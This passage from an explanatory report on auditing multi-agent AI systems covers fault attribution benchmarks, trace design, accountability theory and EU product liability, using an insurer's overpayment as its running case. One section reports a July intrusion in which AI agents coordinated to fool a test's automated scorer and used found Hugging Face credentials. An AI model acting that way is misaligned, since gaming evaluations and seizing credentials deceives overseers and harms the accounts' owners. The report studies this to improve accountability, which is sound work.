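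The calculation also becomes impractical as the number of faults grows. Three faults have eight combinations, so the insurer would need 160 runs to rerun each one 20 times. Twenty faults have more than a million combinations. Sampling some of the orders reduces the work, but the investigator still has to find out, or guess, what would have happened in each sampled order.

### Finding the responsible step automatically

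Since reruns are expensive, researchers have tested whether a language model can find the responsible agent and step by reading the log. They usually start with Who&When, a benchmark that *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced. It was built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions requiring web searches, files and other tools. An algorithm that assembles a team of agents for each question produced 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system is Magentic-One, which engineers designed by hand and whose logs have up to 130 steps.

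The benchmark's definition of responsibility is a version of the but-for test. A mistake is a *decisive error* if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If there are several, the earliest one counts. At the insurer, this would be the intake agent's misreading, because the missed check came later and the raised limit wouldn't appear in the log of the run. Even a method with a perfect score would therefore identify only one of the three causes. The definition also allows later actions to change so that they are correct, but it doesn't specify how much they can change. If every later mistake is corrected too, an early but harmless slip could count as decisive.

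Three experts assigned the 184 labels by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per log. They marked 15% to 30% of their first judgements as uncertain and settled disagreements by discussion. The labels are therefore careful opinions about what would have happened, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp would want them checked against reruns.

Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. They tried each method on both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question. Averaged over these four settings, the results are:

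| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than chance at naming the step. On the automatically assembled teams, reading step by step without being given the correct answer named the right agent in 26.0% of cases, against 29.1% for guessing. This contradicts the paper's claim that every method always beat chance at naming the agent.

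All three methods did worse on longer logs, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps they found almost none of the decisive steps. Step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs rose to 12.3% when the model first read the whole log to choose an agent and then went through only that agent's steps, but this used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once. Using the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently improve results.

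The methods did better in aggregate, where all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often across the Magentic-One failures. That might help an engineer decide which agent to repair first. The methods would provide poor evidence in a dispute about a single payment, because they name the wrong agent in roughly half of individual failures.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, recent models named the fault in most runs, but each run had a single agent, and the models were asked what had gone wrong in the code, not which step was responsible. Newer methods try to work out how the steps depend on one another before assigning responsibility. Shah and Kathrotia describe one called DeFA, which follows dependencies backwards from the failure. It identified both the responsible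 agent and the responsible step more accurately than the other methods compared on Who&When. Another, CEG-Agent, links events, errors and failures in a causal graph. Both methods have to infer which events affected which, although a harness could have recorded much of that information.

### Whether fuller traces help

Having more material doesn't necessarily make a reader better at identifying the fault in a run. Dai and colleagues gave models a run's independent ledger to read along with the harness's record. On the main set of runs, the share in which the models named the fault changed by at most two percentage points. On the runs with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell by six points. The ledger is useful for showing that someone has altered a record, but it mostly repeats what an unaltered record already contains.

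Tracing an agent's contribution can depend heavily on information missing from the first record. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of AI-written security patches that passed their tests but left the code vulnerable. In that study, the original mistake was rarely in the step that made the final edit, and the judges disagreed most about where the mistake was when the trace kept only the final version of the file. Wijk and colleagues likewise couldn't judge how sophisticated the agents' coordination was until OpenAI gave them the larger set of transcripts.

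In Shah and Kathrotia's planted-fault experiment, the most important fields were the links between pieces of content, which let a program work backwards from the failure. Other fields mattered less, though leaving out the approvals and the identifiers for cached model state still reduced the share of faulty steps found from 98.3% to 65.0%. Leaving out the record of what each summary had dropped reduced it to 83.3%. An OpenTelemetry-style trace, with times, roles and tool-call identifiers, allowed only 10.8% of faulty steps to be found, slightly less than a bare list of tool calls.

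The 98.3% isn't comparable with the 14.2% on Who&When, because Who&When contains failures that occurred naturally and its logs lack the fields that the backward search needs. Only 20 of the 120 planted faults involved delegation to another agent. The experiment gives an organisation a good reason to record where content came from, but it doesn't show how often the method would work on real failures in systems with many agents.

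At the insurer, an investigator who traced content back from the transfer would follow the €4,800 figure to the intake agent's reading and then to the page image, and would quickly find the misreading. The investigator would find the missed check only if the record also listed the duty to open the invoice, and the raised limit only if the search extended to the governance record. Tracing content therefore reveals only some of the causes.

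*Implicit execution tracing* is meant to recover authorship from the text itself when no usable log survives or the log no longer shows which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues report that in controlled experiments they could partly recover information about responsibility without conventional logs, but they stress that nobody can recreate evidence a system never captured. Even perfect recovery would show only who wrote each passage, not who asked for it or whether it changed anything.

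### Tracing assignments in the July intrusion

Wijk and colleagues applied some of these ideas to far more agents than the insurer has. One agent on the message board coordinated several large projects, mostly attempts to fool the test's automated scorer. It gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on.

The investigators estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. They call these figures uncertain because the estimate combines two ways of deciding whether a message was an assignment.

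Counting only the coordinator's own messages understates how far its instructions spread. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, or about 200 to 575 of the roughly 1,200 agents.

This is evidence about initiation, but an agent may ignore an assignment it receives or may already be doing the same work. In the attack on Hugging Face, orders seem to explain only part of what happened. AI models examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled every motive they found. Only 25 agents had a label for a direct assignment or a division of labour, while 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, but the gap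 is wide enough to suggest many agents would have joined without being told to.

The coordinator wasn't one of the attack's main organisers either. The search for Hugging Face credentials apparently began with a request from the agent that had founded the board. A different agent found the credentials, probably on the orders of a third. The investigators infer that order from one sentence in the finder's reasoning, where it mentions having to report back, so the attribution depends on how they read that sentence. A stored parent link would have shown which agent gave the order.

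Being first is also a poor guide to who made a difference. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created and announced a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created one that did receive messages. The practice then spread, and at least one agent clearly copied a mailbox it had seen. A rule that credits the earliest agent would credit the one whose mailbox nobody used. Since the two agents apparently had the idea independently within hours of each other, the board would probably have had mailboxes even if either agent had been absent.

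The same might be true of the attack. Nobody can tell from the transcripts whether it would have gone ahead without the coordinator, or without the agent that found the credentials, because other agents were pursuing the same goals. A but-for test would require rerunning a very large group of agents many times with one of them removed. OpenAI states that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and closed it to its own researchers as well, so outside investigators couldn't have tried even a small version of this test with the original model.

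## From contribution to responsibility

When an agent contributes to an outcome, a person or an organisation still has to answer for it. The insurer's intake agent misread the invoice, but nobody can discipline a language model or recover €4,320 from it. The person or organisation responsible may have had little to do with the events of 17 June.

### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. At the insurer, the head of claims might answer to the board, and the insurer to a regulator.

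The definition excludes some things people often call accountability. A company that publishes its logs is transparent, but Bovens wouldn't call it accountable unless a particular forum examines its conduct. The consequences only have to be possible, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An audit office, for instance, can usually expose waste but has to rely on parliament to put pressure on a minister.

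Causing harm and having to answer for it often go together, but not always. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) combines Bovens's definition of accountability with the idea from moral philosophy that people deserve blame for harm they cause through faulty actions. Someone who deserves blame is almost always accountable, but people who didn't directly cause the harm may also have to answer for it because of their position, their ability to explain what happened, or their ability to pay.

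Nian and colleagues' verdict includes a responsible component or chain of components. At the insurer, that chain might end at "intake agent, model version 3.2". Someone still has to work out from job roles, contracts and law which person or company is accountable for that component. An organisation can make this easier by naming an owner for every agent before an incident.

### The argument that accountability needs auditability

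Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To hold someone to account for what an agent did, a forum must establish what happened and who was responsible.
2. To establish this, it needs trustworthy evidence, which the agent system must leave.
3. Therefore, if the system isn't auditable, no forum can hold anyone to account for what it did.

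The first premise fits how political scientists describe accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen (2015), who says accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", as well as applying standards and sanctions.

This conclusion depends heavily on how accountability is defined, though. Nian and colleagues define it as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and their formal version requires an auditor to do both from the record alone. That makes the conclusion true almost by definition. Bovens's definition lets the forum use any evidence it can get, so anyone defending the conclusion under that definition has to answer some counterexamples.

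One is *strict liability*, under which a party must pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. Suppose a law made insurers refund every customer whom an automated system underpaid. A customer would only have to show the invoice and the payment, and nobody would need to know which agent made the mistake. The law can therefore assign a cost without an audit trail. But nobody would have to explain the error, and it might happen to the next customer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly argues that an exclusive focus on who must pay overlooks useful aspects of responsibility. The first premise holds if accountability includes judging conduct, but not if it means only compensation.

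Strict liability also rarely eliminates the need for evidence. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant doesn't have to prove fault but must still prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them.

A more serious objection is that witnesses can also provide evidence, as they did in court long before computers kept logs. The employee who raised the payment limit can say who asked for it, and colleagues can confirm or deny this. The second premise is therefore too strong in requiring the evidence to come from the system. It is more plausible for events inside a run, because usually no person saw them and an agent's own explanation is weak evidence. A better premise would be that a forum needs trustworthy evidence from some source, and that the system's record is often the only such source for an agent's actions.

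Auditability is also not enough by itself. The insurer could seal a perfect record and let nobody outside the claims department read it, or show it only to an auditor who has no power to demand answers. METR and Redwood's investigators had unusually rich records of the July intrusion, but their scope was limited and they had no power to impose consequences. In Bovens's terms, they were an informed forum that could judge only part of the conduct.

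Nian and colleagues argue that better-behaved models would not make audits less important, because many failures come from changing tools, outside services, human approvals and combinations of agents. Even a perfectly aligned model could be part of a system that nobody can audit. This seems right, and the insurer's raised limit is an example. Their evidence that current systems fall short is weaker. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, but a security flaw doesn't show that a project's records are inadequate. They call the scan indirect evidence and acknowledge that they looked at no commercial systems.

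### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, each can blame someone else. Political scientists call this the *problem of many hands*. Bovens describes public policies that pass through committees and across several desks before anyone carries them out. By then, the people who shaped them may have left.

Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, argued in 1996 that computers make this problem worse, and listed three further barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. The insurer could face all four barriers. Several people changed the system, staff might say that models sometimes misread things or that "the AI did it", and the provider's terms of service might exclude liability for errors.

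A forum can deal with many hands in four ways, according to Bovens. Each needs different evidence:

| Approach | Who answers at the insurer | What the forum has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The company | That its system made the overpayment |
| Hierarchical | The chief executive, who can then question the managers below | The same, and later who was in charge of what |
| Collective | Any member of the claims team | Who belonged to the team |
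| Individual | Each person, in proportion to their own contribution | Who did what, what they knew, and what their job required |

Bovens considers collective accountability hard to justify except in small groups such as cabinets, because it ignores large differences in what people did. He finds individual accountability the most morally adequate approach. It also depends most on a detailed trail. A regulator can fine the insurer as a company without most of the records that a fair disciplinary hearing would need.

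### The moral crumple zone

Even with a detailed trail, people can blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which gave them false information. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that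 workers were trying to clear when the accident began, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes separately from the design and management decisions that made them likely.

An audit trail for agents could repeat this pattern. Suppose a clerk at the insurer approves an inflated claim. The trail contains the clerk's name, the time and the word "approved". It may contain nothing about the manager who gave the clerk 300 claims a day, or the designer who left the invoice off the approval screen. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, 300 claims leave 90 seconds for each. The governance record should therefore list changes to reviewers' workload and screens as system changes, each with an owner and a date.

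### Approvals without a review

An approval event shows that somebody clicked a button, but not that they considered the request. A person who expects every request to be harmless may stop reading them.

In Dai and colleagues' experiment, volunteers flagged only 37% of altered records. They were reading finished records, not approving actions at work, so an organisation can't expect its own staff to catch bad requests at the same rate. But the result is a reason not to assume that a person who looked at something would have noticed the problem.

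A few extra fields make it easier to tell a review from a formality:

| Field | A warning sign | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Four seconds on a 40-page test report | The reviewer may have read it earlier, or left it open over lunch |
| Material shown and opened | The invoice was available, but the clerk didn't open it | Opening a document isn't the same as reading it |
| Refusals and corrections | None in 300 requests | All the requests may have been sound |
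| Requests waiting | 200 in the queue | Some people work quickly and well |

A reviewer's refusal count is informative only over many requests. If 2% of requests deserve refusal and a reviewer catches all of them, the chance of no refusals is about 45% in 40 requests and about 1 in 430 in 300 requests. A reviewer with no refusals after 300 requests is either missing bad requests or receiving fewer than expected. The organisation can find out which by planting requests it knows are bad.

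Ojewale and colleagues include a similar measure in a hospital scenario. An AI system drafts notes and follow-up plans for clinicians to check, and some patients don't get timely follow-up. Investigators would want to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits. A high rate could mean that the drafts were good or that clinicians did little checking, so investigators would have to compare the accepted drafts with the patients' charts.

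The insurer can use such fields to settle a question that mattered for tracing contributions, which was how often a clerk would have caught an inflated claim. Suppose 40 tenfold misreadings went to clerks between 9 May and 1 June:

| What the clerk did | Claims | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the invoice | 31 | 30 |
| Didn't open the invoice | 9 | 0 |

The clerks caught 75% of the errors. The table suggests that they read invoices well but sometimes skipped them, so putting the invoice on the approval screen would probably help more than training them to read invoices. Without the field for opened documents, the insurer might have decided that they needed the training. With the invoice on the screen, the clerks might still catch slightly fewer than 30 in 31 errors, because the invoices they chose to open may have been ones that already looked suspicious.

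### When the trail crosses organisations

The insurer's agents run on another company's model and pay through a bank, so no single organisation holds the whole trail.

The signed pointers that Ojewale and colleagues propose would let the insurer refer to an entry in the provider's log without seeing the log itself. When the model provider switched versions on 9 May, it could have sent the insurer this:

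```
store:       provider-audit-store
log:         deployments
event:       evt-88213
change:      claims-model 3.1 replaced by 3.2
date:        9 May
entry_hash:  7b1e
signature:   model provider
```

The insurer would have learned of the change that day and could have stored the pointer with its own run records. In a later dispute, the provider could show the full entry to an auditor, who would check that its hash matched 7b1e. The auditor would then know that the provider hadn't altered the entry since sending the pointer, but not whether the entry was true in the first place. If the provider had deleted the entry, the insurer would have only the shared fields.

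Companies also need to know what an outside agent is authorised to do. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving agents signed tokens with machine-readable rules. A token might authorise the payment agent to pay property claims of up to €500 for the insurer. A bank that checked the token could have refused the €4,800 transfer, unless somebody at the insurer had issued a new token with a higher limit. That person's authority would then need checking. Nian and colleagues point out that such tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run.

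The hardest case is when the provider holds logs that the insurer needs, because the provider may delete them after 30 days or refuse to share them. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of how several parties, each with part of a record, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding all of it. Implicit execution tracing, their method for recovering authorship from text, would help little. When every agent's identifier was removed, it identified the right agent only about 22% to 24% of the time, though the methods they compared it with did so at most 4% of the time.

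For now, the insurer's best protection is a contract that requires the provider to announce version changes, keep records for an agreed period, stop deleting them when a dispute begins, and let an outside investigator read them. The insurer should also keep its own copy of everything it sends to the model and receives back, since it doesn't need the provider's permission for that.

### Missing evidence in EU product liability law

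The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives companies a legal reason to keep evidence. It treats software as a product, and EU countries must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026. Under a correction published in May 2026, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from that date. Products already on the market before then stay under the old rules.

Suppose a company starts selling an agent in January 2027 that controls home heating. A month later the agent turns off a customer's heating during a frost, and a burst pipe ruins the floor. If the customer sues, the dispute over evidence could go like this:

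1. The customer presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
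4. Once the customer has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

The company can try to rebut either presumption, but this will be difficult if it has no usable records.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal. A company that withholds its logs clearly risks the presumption, but it is less clear what happens if it never kept any. The customer might then rely on another rule, which applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex. Under that rule, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the customer shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The customer could also point to a breach of mandatory safety requirements, which might include the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems, but would have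 to persuade the court that this duty is meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred.

Claims can arrive long after a company has deleted its logs. Injured people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so a company that keeps them only that long may have no logs left to use in its defence.

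EU law also separates compensation from the division of responsibility. If the maker of the heating agent and the maker of a defective component are both liable, the customer can claim full compensation from either. The one that pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law. Evidence of how much each contributed may therefore matter much more to the two companies than to the customer.

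None of this would help the insurer recover its €4,320. The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for injury, property damage, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The insurer's loss is also purely financial, so the insurer would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

### Surveillance and blame

Fields that show whether a clerk really reviewed a claim also let a manager monitor the clerk all day. Time spent, documents opened and refusals could easily become performance targets. A clerk who knows that short reviews look bad can leave each claim open for two minutes without reading it, which would make the records less informative and the job worse.

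Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become a justification for surveillance of workers or users. They want access to the logs to be legitimate, proportionate and auditable. The insurer could follow this by reporting review times for whole teams. It could also let investigators see an individual's records only for a specific incident, and record who looked and why.

People who expect punishment also have a reason to hide mistakes. The usual remedy is *no-blame incident review*, in which staff explain what they did and the organisation looks for causes it can fix, without using their honest accounts to punish them. Reviewers would ask why the control room at Three Mile Island misled its operators, or why the insurer's change tool accepted a €5,000 limit without approval. Bovens allows for this by making learning one of three standards for judging accountability, and he notes that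 many arrangements aren't designed to find fault.

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, however, somebody must be able to face consequences, so an organisation that used only no-blame reviews would hold no individual to account. It could still be accountable as a company, and it could exclude deliberate concealment from no-blame protection. The insurer also can't promise staff that nobody else will ever use their records, because a court might order it to disclose them. Staff should know this before the insurer starts recording how long they take.

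### Who answers for the €4,800 payment

Suppose the head of claims, who owns the system, asked for the €5,000 limit to speed up payments, and an engineer entered it on 2 June.

| Party | Part in the events | What it may have to answer for | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Entered the €5,000 limit | Skipping an approval check, if procedure required one | Engineering manager |
| Approver | Approved a €500 limit on 2 March | The quality of the March review | Risk committee |
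| Business owner | Asked for the higher limit and ran the system with it | Operating the system outside its approval | Board |
| Model provider | Replaced version 3.1 on 9 May | Any promise of notice or accuracy in the contract | Insurer, or a court |

The engineer is the most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone, because the configuration history probably shows the engineer's name next to the new limit. If the tool never prompted for approval and engineers routinely entered limits on request, the engineer did what the job seemed to require. The engineer would bear more responsibility if the tool had displayed a warning and the engineer had dismissed it.

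The March approval covered payments of up to €500, so it didn't cover this one. A hasty reader might still blame the approver too, because the trail records no other approver. If the approver spent one minute on the test report, that was a failure of review, but it wouldn't have caused the overpayment.

Whether the provider is at fault depends on its contract with the insurer. If the insurer accepted automatic updates by using the name "claims-model", the provider may have done nothing wrong, even though the new version probably made misreadings more common. The provider would be in breach if the contract promised 30 days' notice of changes, and the insurer could use its run records from 9 May to help prove the breach.

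That leaves the business owner with the most to explain. The owner had the authority to stop the system and the duty to run it within its approval, but didn't misread an invoice or enter a limit. The owner might say that the approver agreed to the higher limit by telephone. The trail contains no such approval, so the board would have to ask the approver and decide whom to believe if their accounts differ.
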